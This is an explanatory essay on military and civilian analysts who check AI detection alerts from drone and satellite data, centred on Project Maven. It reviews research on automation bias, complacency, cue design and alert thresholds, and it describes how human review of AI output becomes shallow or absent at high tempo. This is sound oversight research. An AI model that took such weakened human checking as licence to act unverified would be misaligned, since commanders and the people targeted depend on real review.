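# Analysts who respond to AI alerts from sensor data: automation bias, over-reliance and the limits of human checking

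## What changes when software filters the data first

Armies, airports, hospitals and network defenders collect more sensor data than their staff can look at. Many of them now use software to search the video, images or logs first for the things its developers trained it to find. A human analyst then deals mainly with what the software has found. An *alert* is a message that the system has found something an analyst should look at. Most organisations that work this way count on the analyst to catch the software's mistakes. For about three decades, researchers have studied how well people catch such mistakes, first in aircraft cockpits and later in medicine, baggage screening and defence. Much of their work concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself.

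The US military's Project Maven began as a filter for drone video. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, founded it with a memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He asked for computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to supply "object detection, classification, and alerts" for video from drones in the campaign against Islamic State. One of his stated aims was to reduce the burden on the people who watched the video. Until then, analysts typically typed what they saw into a spreadsheet by hand, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said in 2017 that it would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three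 times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

### One truck, from the camera to the commander

Suppose a truck stands under trees beside a road, and a drone is circling overhead. (The truck and its numbers are invented. The steps are the usual ones.)

The *sensor* is the drone's camera, and somebody has already selected what it sees by sending the drone to this road. Each video frame goes to a *detection model*, a program trained on labeled images. The model outputs a region of the frame, a class ("truck") and a *score* for how strongly that region resembles the trucks in the training images. Our truck scores 0.62. The system raises an alert for any score above its *threshold*. Whoever configured this system set the threshold at 0.60, so the truck triggers an alert.

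With a little more foliage, the truck might have scored 0.55, and the analyst would have received nothing. Her screen would have looked the same if the road had been empty, or if the object had belonged to a 39th class that the developers never trained the model to find.

The analyst does get the alert, along with a *cue*, which is a mark on the display, such as a box or a highlight, that directs her eye to a place in the data. In the current Maven display, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). The analyst looks at the clip, judges whether it shows a truck and whether the truck matters, and writes a report. A commander reads the report and may decide to send another drone, to strike, or to do nothing. By then the evidence may be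 only the words "one truck", without the score or the video from before and after the clip.

Real pipelines can have more filters than this one. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke of "millions of detects" a day and said the agency was using AI to sift through those as well. So a second program can filter the detection model's output before an analyst sees it. In some cases, analysts no longer take part in the report stage. Whitworth explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the NGA circulates machine-made intelligence products under a standard notice that no human hands have touched them.

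A filter's *hit rate* is the share of real targets that trigger an alert, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that do. Lowering the alert threshold raises both. The *base rate* is the share of the data that contains a real target. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, and it can be low even for a good filter when targets are rare. A supervisor can also test analysts by placing a *seeded test item*, which is a known target or system error, in their work stream and seeing whether they catch it.

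People in other fields do similar work. At an airport, software marks a suspicious shape in the X-ray image of a bag and an officer decides whether to open it. In a security operations centre, which guards an organisation's computer networks, software scores log entries and analysts sort through the alerts. In mammography, software marks or scores breast images and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. Much of the evidence on human checking comes from these settings. It only partly applies to drone video, because the baggage officer and the radiologist can usually still see the whole image with the cue on top, while an analyst who works from alerts may never see the rest of the video.

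### Maven in 2026

The name Maven now refers to two connected things. NGA Maven is the computer vision software, which passed to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in January 2023 and feeds its detections into other platforms, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Maven Smart System is the platform, built by the company Palantir, on which commanders and analysts see such detections alongside other information. Its feeds include drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven now uses language models as well as computer vision.

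In a March 2026 letter, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, and moved its oversight from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office (Reuters, in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. On 1 October a new licence opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps.

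Officials credit Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this pace is due to the software. Manson, who has followed the project for years, told Hendrix that the thousand targets of the first day were not necessarily due to AI.

Not all imagery analysis is driven by alerts yet. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, reports that US agencies still rely mainly on people who scan images by hand. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) regards this as a failure and wants it to change quickly. She writes that analysts at Maven, however, have already moved from exhaustive scanning to a supervisory role.

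### In the loop for the alerts, out of it for the rest

Discussions of such systems usually focus on the human's role. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can stop it.

These definitions are harder to apply to a filter than to a weapon, where it is clear what counts as acting. A filter acts when it raises an alert, but also when it discards video, which it does far more often. For example, ten drones on an eight-hour shift record 80 hours of video. The system raises 120 alerts, each with a ten-second clip. The analyst approves or rejects every alert, and no report goes out without her approval, so she is in the loop, in the ordinary sense, for 20 minutes of video. The software discards the other 79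 hours and 40 minutes without anyone approving or supervising that decision, so she is out of the loop for that footage.

An analyst could be on the loop for the video that the filter discards if she had access to the raw feeds, some way of noticing that the filter was going wrong, and time to look. When an organisation says it has a human in the loop, that claim normally covers only the alerts.

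Even the alerts that reach a person may get little scrutiny. Whitworth said in a speech that Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour, and that a team of 20 using Maven had matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. If a team of 20 split a thousand decisions an hour evenly, each member would have 72 seconds per decision. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined accidents involving driver assistance, airliners and air defence systems, and concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent all errors.

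### Which part of the work the software has taken over

"The software filters, the human decides" is only a rough description. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a more exact one. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may do nearly all of the analysis and none of the acting.

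Maven began in 2017 at the analysis stage, drawing boxes around trucks. Software is now moving into the stages before and after it. The NGA plans a service that continuously offers options to the people who task its satellites, which would help them acquire information. At the decision stage, the Maven Smart System has a tool that proposes which aircraft and munition to assign to each target, according to Tom's Hardware. People still take the final action, at least according to Palantir, which says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. But the people who approve targets choose from a list that the analysis stage produced. If the software labels a tractor as a truck, the tool may propose a munition suited to a truck.

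The other theory concerns the analyst's *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots among others, set these out as three levels in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). At the first level, our analyst perceives a truck under the trees. At the second, she understands that it is the third truck this week to stop at the same house after dark. At the third, she expects it to leave before dawn by the north road.

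A detection model supplies fragments of material for the first level. The second and third levels depend on what an analyst remembers from the hours when little happened, which the filter removes. She may well lose something at those levels, although she could also spend the time she saves on this kind of thinking.

### Errors in both directions

Automation bias is a tendency that shows in two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong alert or conclusion. Suppose a box labeled "vehicle with mounted weapon" appears around a pickup. The analyst could wind back ten minutes and watch two men load drainpipes onto it, but she relies on the label (the bias) and reports a weapon (the error). An *omission error* is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a motorcycle crosses a field in plain view on the raw feed, but the model gives it a low score, so no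 box appears and the analyst doesn't notice it.

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. If one label in ten is wrong, an analyst who opens the underlying video for one alert in two hundred is complacent, even if no harm results. *Over-reliance* is a broader term for giving a system's alerts, or the absence of alerts, more weight than its accuracy warrants. If a model often misses vehicles under trees, an analyst who tells a patrol that the road is clear because no alert has come in for an hour is over-relying on it.

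The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is correct or more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, after a week of alerts that boxed goats and haystacks, an analyst might dismiss a box around a truck under netting because it looks like another haystack.

All of these terms are defined relative to the system's real accuracy, so nobody can diagnose them from behaviour alone. An analyst who accepts 95 percent of alerts may not be checking them at all, or she may be checking each one carefully in a week when 95 percent were right. Her own account may not help much either. Stephen Hood, a researcher at the NGA, ran two sets of controlled experiments on people who received advice from an AI system. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports that participants who got more explanation with the advice said they relied on it more, when in fact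 they did not.

Hood also found the two errors in different people. Participants who rated themselves as non-experts were more likely to accept the advice when its presentation changed each time, while self-rated experts engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Pierson sees something similar among imagery analysts, who she says treat automation as merely advisory even where models outperform people, partly because they worry about their own place. She grants that this caution is also a way to manage risk, since each analyst is personally accountable for a judgment that may lead to military action. Algorithm aversion, as used here, does not include refusing to rely on a model that no one has validated for the task.

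### The case for filtering

Analysts were not watching all the video before software filtered it, so these problems are not an argument for going back to manual review. In 2017 the department had millions of hours of video, more than its workforce could keep up with. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the project, said that adding 1,000 more analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). The NGA expects that its data may triple over five to ten years. Video that analysts have no time to open gets no human check at all, so even a filter that misses a third of the trucks would be an improvement.

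The work is also tiring and dull. AIwire (2017) reported a talk in which Shanahan described analysts who stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time. On another occasion, he said the mundane tasks around watching video took up 80 percent of their time. Neither figure measures how many targets tired analysts miss late in a shift, though they probably miss some.

Filtering could also give analysts more time for unfamiliar activity. *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, by Lopez, reports an estimate from Susan Kalweit, then the NGA's director of analysis, that analysts might spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places everyone was already watching, and less than a tenth on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places. A model that recognizes 38 classes of object suits the familiar work. It won't find unfamiliar activity, but it can free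 analysts to look for it. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that Whitworth credited computer vision with a 40 percent rise in the imagery that analysts sorted through in one year. That figure counts images, so it would also rise if analysts checked less carefully.

Unaided analysts also miss targets. The NGA says Maven's models are becoming at least as accurate as human detection, but gives no figures. A single case is on record in some detail. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book about the project, describes the 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it.

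The detection was the kind of success the project's founders had hoped for. The survivor, Barakat, said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The strike killed both friends and took off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he told the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but the people who acted on the detection were wrong about who was inside.

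## Choosing what the analyst sees: raw data, cues or conclusions

Once the software has found our truck, whoever sets up the watch must decide what the analyst sees. She could get the whole video with a box around the truck, only a sentence that mentions one truck at a house on the north road, or something in between. Usually, the more of the interpretation the software does, the less she has to look through and the less she can find out for herself.

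Five common options follow, starting with the one that takes over the least of the analyst's work. Endsley's levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding, anticipating) help describe what she still does herself under each one. The options also differ in how much she learns about things no model was built to detect, such as what is normal for the place, what is happening nearby, and whether the camera works.

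### One truck on five screens

The mildest option is to show all the data and add cues. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes such a display for a submarine officer. The full periscope panorama runs across the upper part of the screen. The software draws a rectangle around each man-made object it identifies and shows the object's distance, class and confidence score beside it. In our case, the analyst would watch the whole video, with a box around the truck. She can still work at all three of Endsley's levels. She knows that the yard is usually full of children at this hour, and she can see that today it is empty. She can also see if the lens fogs over. Her eye will go to the boxes, and people tend to miss targets that carry no cue, as the thesis *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* found, but everything the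 camera recorded is still on her screen.

Showing the analyst all the raw data saves very little labour, since somebody still has to watch all the video, and sending it takes bandwidth. *UAV-Assisted Maritime Search and Rescue* (2024) describes a drone that looks for people in the sea over a limited radio link. Software on the drone makes preliminary detections, a computer on the ground examines those regions more closely, and the operator receives the whole scene. Sending her only the regions with detections would have used less bandwidth.

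A *ranked queue* splits the data into clips or images and sorts them by score. The analyst works down from the top until she runs out of time. In principle, the software withholds nothing. The truck behind thicker foliage, which scored 0.55 and would have produced no alert, is a little further down the queue, and she may reach it on a quiet day. She still does her own perceiving, one clip at a time, but understanding is harder because the clips are sorted by score instead of time. Tuesday's truck may appear next to a truck from another valley, and the uneventful hours that would have taught her what is normal end up at the bottom. Clips from a broken camera end up there too, because the model finds no trucks in foggy images and gives them low scores.

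The third option, used at the start of our example, is to show the analyst alerts, each with a short clip and a link to the raw data. At the first of Endsley's levels, she perceives only what the software has picked out unless she follows the link. If she follows it, she can rewind, look at the house next door and recover much of what she needs for the other two levels. But she can only do this where there is an alert. A failed feed and an empty road both produce no alerts, and her screen looks the same in both cases.

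With a *finished identification*, the analyst no longer sees the picture, only a symbol for "truck" on a map, with a time and perhaps a score. The software has done the perceiving and part of the understanding, which leaves her to relate the symbols to one another. She may do this better than before, since three truck symbols at the same house on three nights are easier to spot on a map than in hours of video. But if the software labels a pickup carrying drainpipes a "vehicle with mounted weapon", she can't see the mistake. A symbol with a score of 0.61 also looks as certain as one with 0.99 unless the designer makes the difference visible. And if the camera's position data is off, the symbol appears on the wrong house with no sign of the error.

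The last option is a *written report*, such as "A truck stopped at the house for the third night running, probably to deliver supplies." Here software has done the work of perception and understanding and, with the word "probably", has started on anticipation. The analyst can compare the text with what she knows from other sources, and notice if it contradicts itself or yesterday's report. But she can't tell from a report about trucks that its writer, human or machine, left out a motorcycle. Text also takes time to read. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), on AI support for ships' crews, recommends short phrases tied to the scene and advises against paragraphs during urgent manoeuvres.

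### Coming back to a task that the software was doing

Psychologists have studied what people lose when they hand over a task and then have to take it back. They call it the *out-of-the-loop problem*: people who have left a task to automation are slower and worse at it when the automation fails than people who were doing it all along. (Despite the name, this is not the same as having a human out of the loop. Someone with the out-of-the-loop problem may have every power to step in, and simply no longer know what is going on.)

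The standard demonstration of this problem is Endsley and Kiris (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Some used it as an adviser, and others let it decide. When the system failed, everyone had to decide alone, and those who had let the system decide took longer. They had perceived the information well enough (the first of Endsley's levels) but had understood less of what it meant (the second). Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from active work to passive monitoring.

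If this carries over to image analysis, an analyst who receives finished identifications may be able to list the past week's trucks but be slow to say what they were doing there. For her, taking over from the system may just mean answering a patrol leader who phones to ask whether the house is usually this quiet. Over months she may also lose some of her skill in image analysis, which is a separate problem from not having followed that day's events.

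Onnasch and colleagues (2014) statistically combined the results of experiments on this question in a meta-analysis. They found that as designers automate more of a task, people perform better in routine operation but worse when the automation fails, and their situation awareness declines. This is nicknamed the "lumberjack" principle, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses grew most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. By this account, a system that only draws boxes is somewhat safer than the tool in Maven that proposes a munition for each target.

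Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the principle in 2019. They had tested professional operators in a realistic control-room simulator, with the procedures and alarms of a real plant, and the trade-off did not appear. They concluded that a result obtained mostly with simple laboratory tasks may not hold in complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, measured situation awareness in the wrong way, and perhaps tested too few people to find an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings showed signs of the trade-off.

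It is hard to say which side is right. The reply identifies real weaknesses, but these are reasons to doubt a null result, not evidence that the trade-off exists in control rooms. Neither side tested people who look at imagery. Control-room operators also have what seems an important safeguard, because their instruments keep displaying the state of the plant whatever the automation does, and their colleagues are watching the same instruments. An analyst with the full video on her screen is in a similar position, while an analyst with a list of alerts has nothing comparable to fall back on. So even if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, their result is reassuring mainly for displays that keep the raw data visible.

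### Boxes on radar images

A designer who leaves the raw data on screen still has to choose what the cues look like. The usual choice is a box, which is not obviously useful. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports a test of boxes for the US Air Force. Twelve observers searched for a Scud missile launcher in radar images taken from an F-15 fighter. The launcher was about ten pixels long and appeared in every image, parked near a van and a truck that resembled it, so the task was to say which bright patch was the launcher. None of the observers had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with such images.

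Each observer viewed 180 images twice, once without cues and once with four boxes on each image, placed by an algorithm on the most conspicuous spots. In a third of the images, all four boxes were in the wrong place. In another third, the launcher and the similar truck each had a box, and in the remaining third, all three vehicles had one. The observers knew that they could choose something outside the boxes, and they could switch the boxes off with a button.

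The boxes made no overall difference to performance. Observers found the launcher in 79 percent of the images both with and without boxes, and took about five and a half seconds either way. But the boxes raised their confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. Confidence and accuracy diverged most in the most cluttered terrain, among scattered pines and bushes, where confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63 to 62 percent.

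The average conceals a difference between good boxes and bad ones:

| What the four boxes marked | Launcher found |
|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% |
| None of the vehicles | 71% |
| The launcher and the similar truck | 80% |
| All three vehicles | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that wrong boxes are worse than none. That may well be true, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses different sets of images. The 71 percent comes from the 60 images in which the algorithm missed every vehicle, and the 79 percent from all 180. Those 60 images may be harder or easier for people than the rest. At the open site, which had little vegetation, observers found the launcher in 100 percent of the images with four wrong boxes, against 95 percent in the unaided block, and the wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped them. Comparing the same 60 images with and without boxes would have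 been fairer.

Boxes on the launcher and its lookalike probably hardly helped because they did not narrow down the choice that gave the observers trouble. A name might have, and some older experiments reviewed by See and colleagues gave people one. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) showed participants infrared images of seven classes of ship, along with an identification from software that was right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The software's suggestions helped people identify more ships correctly at all three levels. When Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) added a time limit, only the suggestions that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time gave a clear benefit. Adams (1991) found the largest gain where the software was accurate and the picture badly distorted. In all three experiments, participants still had the picture and could overrule the name, so the results support showing an identification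 next to the image but not replacing the image with one.

A designer can also show the analyst more than one possible name for an object. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) let participants call up either the software's single closest match or its three closest matches in order. The list of three gave the best results of any format in the experiment when the software raised few false alarms, but the worst when the false-alarm rate was 40 percent. Perhaps people with a poor list spent their effort on choosing among three wrong answers. A format that does best in a trial with a good model may need another trial when the model gets worse, for instance because the army has moved from desert to forest.

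### An arrow, a map or a picture

The clearest evidence that a helpful cue can also be dangerous comes from *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), a laboratory study in Colorado. Wickens helped originate the lumberjack principle, so he had a stake in the result. Students wore headsets that project images onto the real scene, in a room with 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks, many of them much alike. In each round they studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it in the room.

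In some rounds the students had no help. In others the headset displayed an arrow that kept pointing at the target, a small map of the room with the target marked, or a constant picture of the target with no hint of where it was. For 28 of the 56 students, the cues were always right. The other 28 had been warned that the cues might be wrong. In two of their twelve rounds, the target was missing and a lookalike stood in the room instead. The arrow and the map then led to the lookalike, and the right answer was to report that the target was not there.

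The researchers use a simple model of how such searches work. Someone without a cue inspects the objects one after another and on average finds the target halfway through, so the search time is

*search time = a + nT/2*

where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time it takes to reject one of them, and *a* is the time to confirm the target and press the button. *T* came to roughly 0.4 seconds, so going through half of 48 objects costs about ten seconds. An arrow removes nearly all of that and leaves *a + T*. With the map, the searcher also has to work out which object in the room corresponds to the mark. The picture leaves most of the search in place, though a striking colour may rule out some objects at a glance.

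As the model predicts, the arrow was fastest, and it saved about ten seconds a round. The picture was actually slower than no cue at all. Accuracy without help was about 65 percent, and every kind of cue improved on that, even for the students whose cues were sometimes wrong. But those students did very differently depending on whether the cue in front of them was one of the good ones:

| Cue | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when it was wrong |
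|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

When the cue was wrong, the map and the arrow produced nearly identical results. (One sentence in the paper gives 57 percent for the picture, which does not fit the error rate of about 60 percent stated elsewhere.) Students took longer with a wrong arrow than with a right one, so they seem to have hesitated before going along with it.

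Warden and colleagues attribute the gap to the final step, confirming the target. A student who followed the arrow had to compare the object with a picture she remembered from several seconds before. A student with the picture still in view could compare the two directly, and took the time to do so. This is plausible, but the picture had another advantage, which they say little about. When the target was missing, the arrow pointed at the wrong object, while the picture still accurately showed the target. So part of the gap may arise because the arrow was false and the picture was accurate, in which case it would shrink if the software displayed the wrong picture.

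Whether the arrow or the picture is the better cue depends on how often cues are wrong and what happens after a wrong pick. The figures in the table imply that 100 searches with 17 wrong cues would produce about 76 correct answers with the arrow and 74 with the picture, and the arrow is much faster. If the percentages stayed the same at other error rates, which they might not, the picture would overtake the arrow once about 23 percent of cues were wrong. However, in the 17 searches with no target in the room, arrow users would pick an innocent object about 15 times and picture users about 10 times. Few commanders would care about that difference if a pick only sends a second drone, but the picture is worth the extra seconds if a pick sends a missile.

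The students were novices and finding toy blocks is a strange task, but the result agrees with an earlier experiment with soldiers. As Warden and colleagues describe it, Yeh and Wickens (2001) cued possible enemy targets with 85 percent reliability, either on a handheld display or by an arrow in a headset. The arrow again helped more when it was right and did more harm when it raised a false alarm.

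Designers of ships' bridges are still moving towards the more compelling kind of cue. *Foundation models on the bridge* recommends showing hazard outlines in the camera view, with distance, bearing and a suggested corridor. This is probably right on a bridge, because a crew that steers around a harmless log loses only a minute. The paper also recommends keeping a map beside the camera view for wider context, and marking uncertainty and when the software last detected the object. These would help guard against an out-of-date arrow, if people look at them.

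### Tints and blurs

If a system draws boxes only around objects that score at least 0.60, an object that scores 0.59 gets no box, even though the difference in score is tiny. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tested an alternative called *soft highlighting*, which tints each part of an image red in proportion to its score. They trained a neural network to find McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite images of American suburbs, and scored each part of an image by how likely it was to contain one. For comparison, *hard highlighting* drew a red square wherever the score exceeded 0.5, which gave about six squares per image.

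In one experiment, 90 online workers each searched 36 images, two thirds of which contained a restaurant. They found 70.7 percent of the restaurants with the tint, 62.8 percent with the squares and 43.9 percent with the bare image. A buzzer sounded when they clicked in the wrong place, and they could try again. Analysts get no such immediate feedback, so another experiment withheld it until participants had given a final answer. Detection fell to 34 percent with the tint, 29 percent with the squares and 18 percent without help. Both kinds of highlighting also led people to report more restaurants that weren't there.

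To weigh hits against false alarms, Kneusel and Mozer computed *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets. It is zero for pure guessing and does not rise just because a person answers "yes" more often. Across all participants in the stricter experiment, it was 2.70 with the tint, 2.49 with squares and 1.90 without help. The network alone scored between 1.97 and 2.19, depending on where they set its threshold. People with either kind of highlighting therefore did better than people or the network alone. The advantage of the tint over the squares is less certain, because the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance when they calculated *d′* for each person separately.

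People took 11.3 seconds to give up on an image with no restaurant when they had the tint, and 9.6 seconds when they had squares. At these speeds, the tint would lower the number of empty images an analyst clears in an hour from 375 to about 319. A third of the images in the experiment were empty, but in a real watch nearly all of them are, so the delay would matter more in practice than it did in the experiment. The tint may still be worth using. The participants were also novices at this search. Kneusel and Mozer leave open how much experts would gain, and note that experts typically reject boxes.

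A system can also direct the analyst's attention by blurring everything except the suspected target, which researchers call *subtractive cueing*. *Effects of Clutter and Cueing Methods in AI-supported Visual Search* (Boursier, 2026) compared blur with boxes around the target in a thesis experiment with 20 participants and aerial images. The two methods did equally well in simple scenes, but in cluttered scenes participants responded faster with blur and found the work less demanding.

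The study had only twenty participants, and blurring can also hide information the analyst needs. A box covers a few pixels of the raw data, but blurring everything outside the software's chosen spot degrades nearly all of it. If the software picks the wrong spot, it blurs the right one. The blur also obscures neighbouring activity and many signs of a failing sensor. The analyst's loss is therefore closer to that from a cropped clip than from a mark on the full image. A switch to turn the blur off would help a good deal.

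A larger maritime experiment with 120 participants, *The Effects of AI Highlighting Methods and Display Color Coding*, compared blur and boxes with plain text alerts on both colour and monochrome displays. Many older surveillance sensors deliver only monochrome images, where a coloured box stands out but the target may not. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. Participants searched without support, then with it, then without it again. The last search applies Endsley and Kiris's question to boxes by testing whether people who have searched with cues for a while do worse when the cues stop than they did at the start. A unit that may lose its software to jamming or a failed update needs to know this about its own display, and comparing aided with unaided search does not answer the question.

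A cue can mark where items are without judging which ones are targets. Li, Wolfe and Hulleman report that people made fewer errors in a noisy display when marks appeared at the position of every item, targets and non-targets alike. Presumably such marks keep people from skipping parts of the image. This suggests that a weak model could be used in imagery analysis to mark everything that might be an object, leaving the analyst to decide which objects matter.

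The timing of the cue also matters. Kneusel and Mozer review experiments in which Zheng and colleagues (2004) gave radiologists the software's marks either together with the image or after a first reading. The radiologists did worse when the marks came with the image, chiefly because they missed more of the unmarked targets. Showing the marks after a first reading had little effect either way, and it requires someone to read every image without them first. In a display with many live feeds, too many flashing marks may also become a nuisance. *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights* (2025) notes that coloured highlights steer attention in such displays, but that their timing, duration and frequency need careful design.

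### How much raw data to keep within reach

If an organisation counts on the analyst to catch the software's mistakes, she needs access to data that would reveal them. The drainpipes are visible in the video from ten minutes before the alert but not in the ten-second clip, so even a careful analyst who sees only the clip will miss them. "Access to raw data" can therefore mean very different things. The clip is raw data in a sense, but so are the hour of video before it, footage of the same road from the day before, and the feed from the next drone along.

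The analyst's time limits what she can use. At 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she has four minutes for each. If checking an alert means winding back and watching ten minutes of video at normal speed, she can check at most 48, even if she does nothing else. A display that plays those ten minutes in one minute, or shows a still from each minute in a row, lets her check every alert. At 72 seconds per decision, the pace that Army leaders want from Maven, even this shorter check would take most of the time available. An organisation that sets such a pace has in effect chosen to give analysts only the finished identification, even if its software links to the underlying data.

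Somebody also has to store the video, send it over the network and give the analyst permission to open it. A project can cut these costs without anyone noticing for months, because the alerts keep arriving. It is cheaper to decide at the start which stretch of raw data belongs to each alert, and to keep it for as long as anyone may rely on the report.

Access to the video around alerts doesn't help analysts spot what never triggers one. Even a few facts about each feed would help, and they would fit on one line of the screen: whether the feed is running, when the software last detected anything on it, and how that compares with a usual day. A camera that normally yields 15 detections a shift but has yielded none since dawn is worth checking.

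### Which display for which job

A team that watches one place for hours before a raid should see everything, with cues added. It has only a few feeds, so watching them in full is feasible, and it needs to know what is normal at this house and who the people nearby are. In the 2019 raid in Syria, lives depended on who was in the vehicle, and a box on the image does not help an analyst work that out. For such a team, a tint or box alongside an intact image is a useful second check, but blurring is a bad idea.

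A ranked queue works best for a large archive with no deadline, such as a year of satellite images being searched for every new airstrip. Ranking takes the images out of time order, but this does little harm because the analyst knows what she is looking for and can identify it from a single image. She can stop when new finds become rare, and return to the lower-ranked images when more staff or a better model becomes available.

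When there are more live feeds than anyone can watch, alerts are almost unavoidable. The evidence on cues favours keeping a reference picture of the target next to the clip, at least where a wrong identification could get somebody killed. Warden's students were slower with such a picture, but many more of them noticed that the object was the wrong one. Where the danger is close and a false alarm does little harm, as when a ship is approaching a floating container, the faster response an arrow allows matters more.

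Finished identifications make most sense where people can read the raw data only badly or not at all. Most analysts could not interpret the raw returns behind a radar track, and Adams found that software helped most with the most distorted images. Finished identifications also suit a planner who wants to see a week of movements on one map. In both cases, somebody should know how often the identifications are right for the terrain and season, because the person looking at the symbols can't tell.

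A written report suits readers who would never have opened the video, such as a commander with several other locations to monitor, but it doesn't give an analyst enough information to verify it. Suppose the report says only that a truck was probably delivering supplies to a house. The analyst can object if she happens to know that the house is empty, but she would have to open the video to find out whether there was a truck.

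## Setting the alert threshold

With a threshold of 0.65 instead of 0.60, our truck would not have triggered an alert. The threshold determines how many targets the software misses and how many false alerts the analyst has to open, and it affects how carefully she looks at each alert. Even a ranked queue has a threshold in practice, which is the score of the last alert the analyst has time to open.

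### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a detection model scores a thousand images with trucks and a thousand without. Most images with trucks score high and most of the others score low, but a truck under netting may score lower than a haystack with a truck-like shadow. On a graph, the scores form two overlapping humps. The threshold is a vertical line through both, and every image to the right of it triggers an alert. Moving the line left catches more trucks but also causes more false alerts. Only a better model or clearer images can reduce the overlap.

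*Signal detection theory* describes the humps as two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is *d′*, the measure Kneusel and Mozer used for people searching satellite images. It follows from the two error rates:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A filter with 95 percent hits (*z* = 1.64) and 1 percent false alarms (*z* = −2.33) has a *d′* of 3.97. In theory, moving the threshold changes both rates but not *d′*. Real scores fit the theory only roughly, which is why the *d′* of Kneusel and Mozer's network varied a little with its threshold.

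The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common targets are. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate and *B* the base rate, then

*positive predictive value = HB / (HB + F(1 − B))*

### A million tiles a day

In this invented example, a team receives 1,000,000 image tiles a day, of which 100 contain a target. The scores follow normal curves with a *d′* of about 3.97, and an analyst spends 30 seconds on each alert. The team is considering two thresholds:

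| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.088% |
| True alerts a day | 95 | 80 |
| False alerts a day | about 10,000 | about 880 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.9% | 8% |
| Analyst-hours a day | 84 | 8 |
| Targets missed | 5 | 20 |

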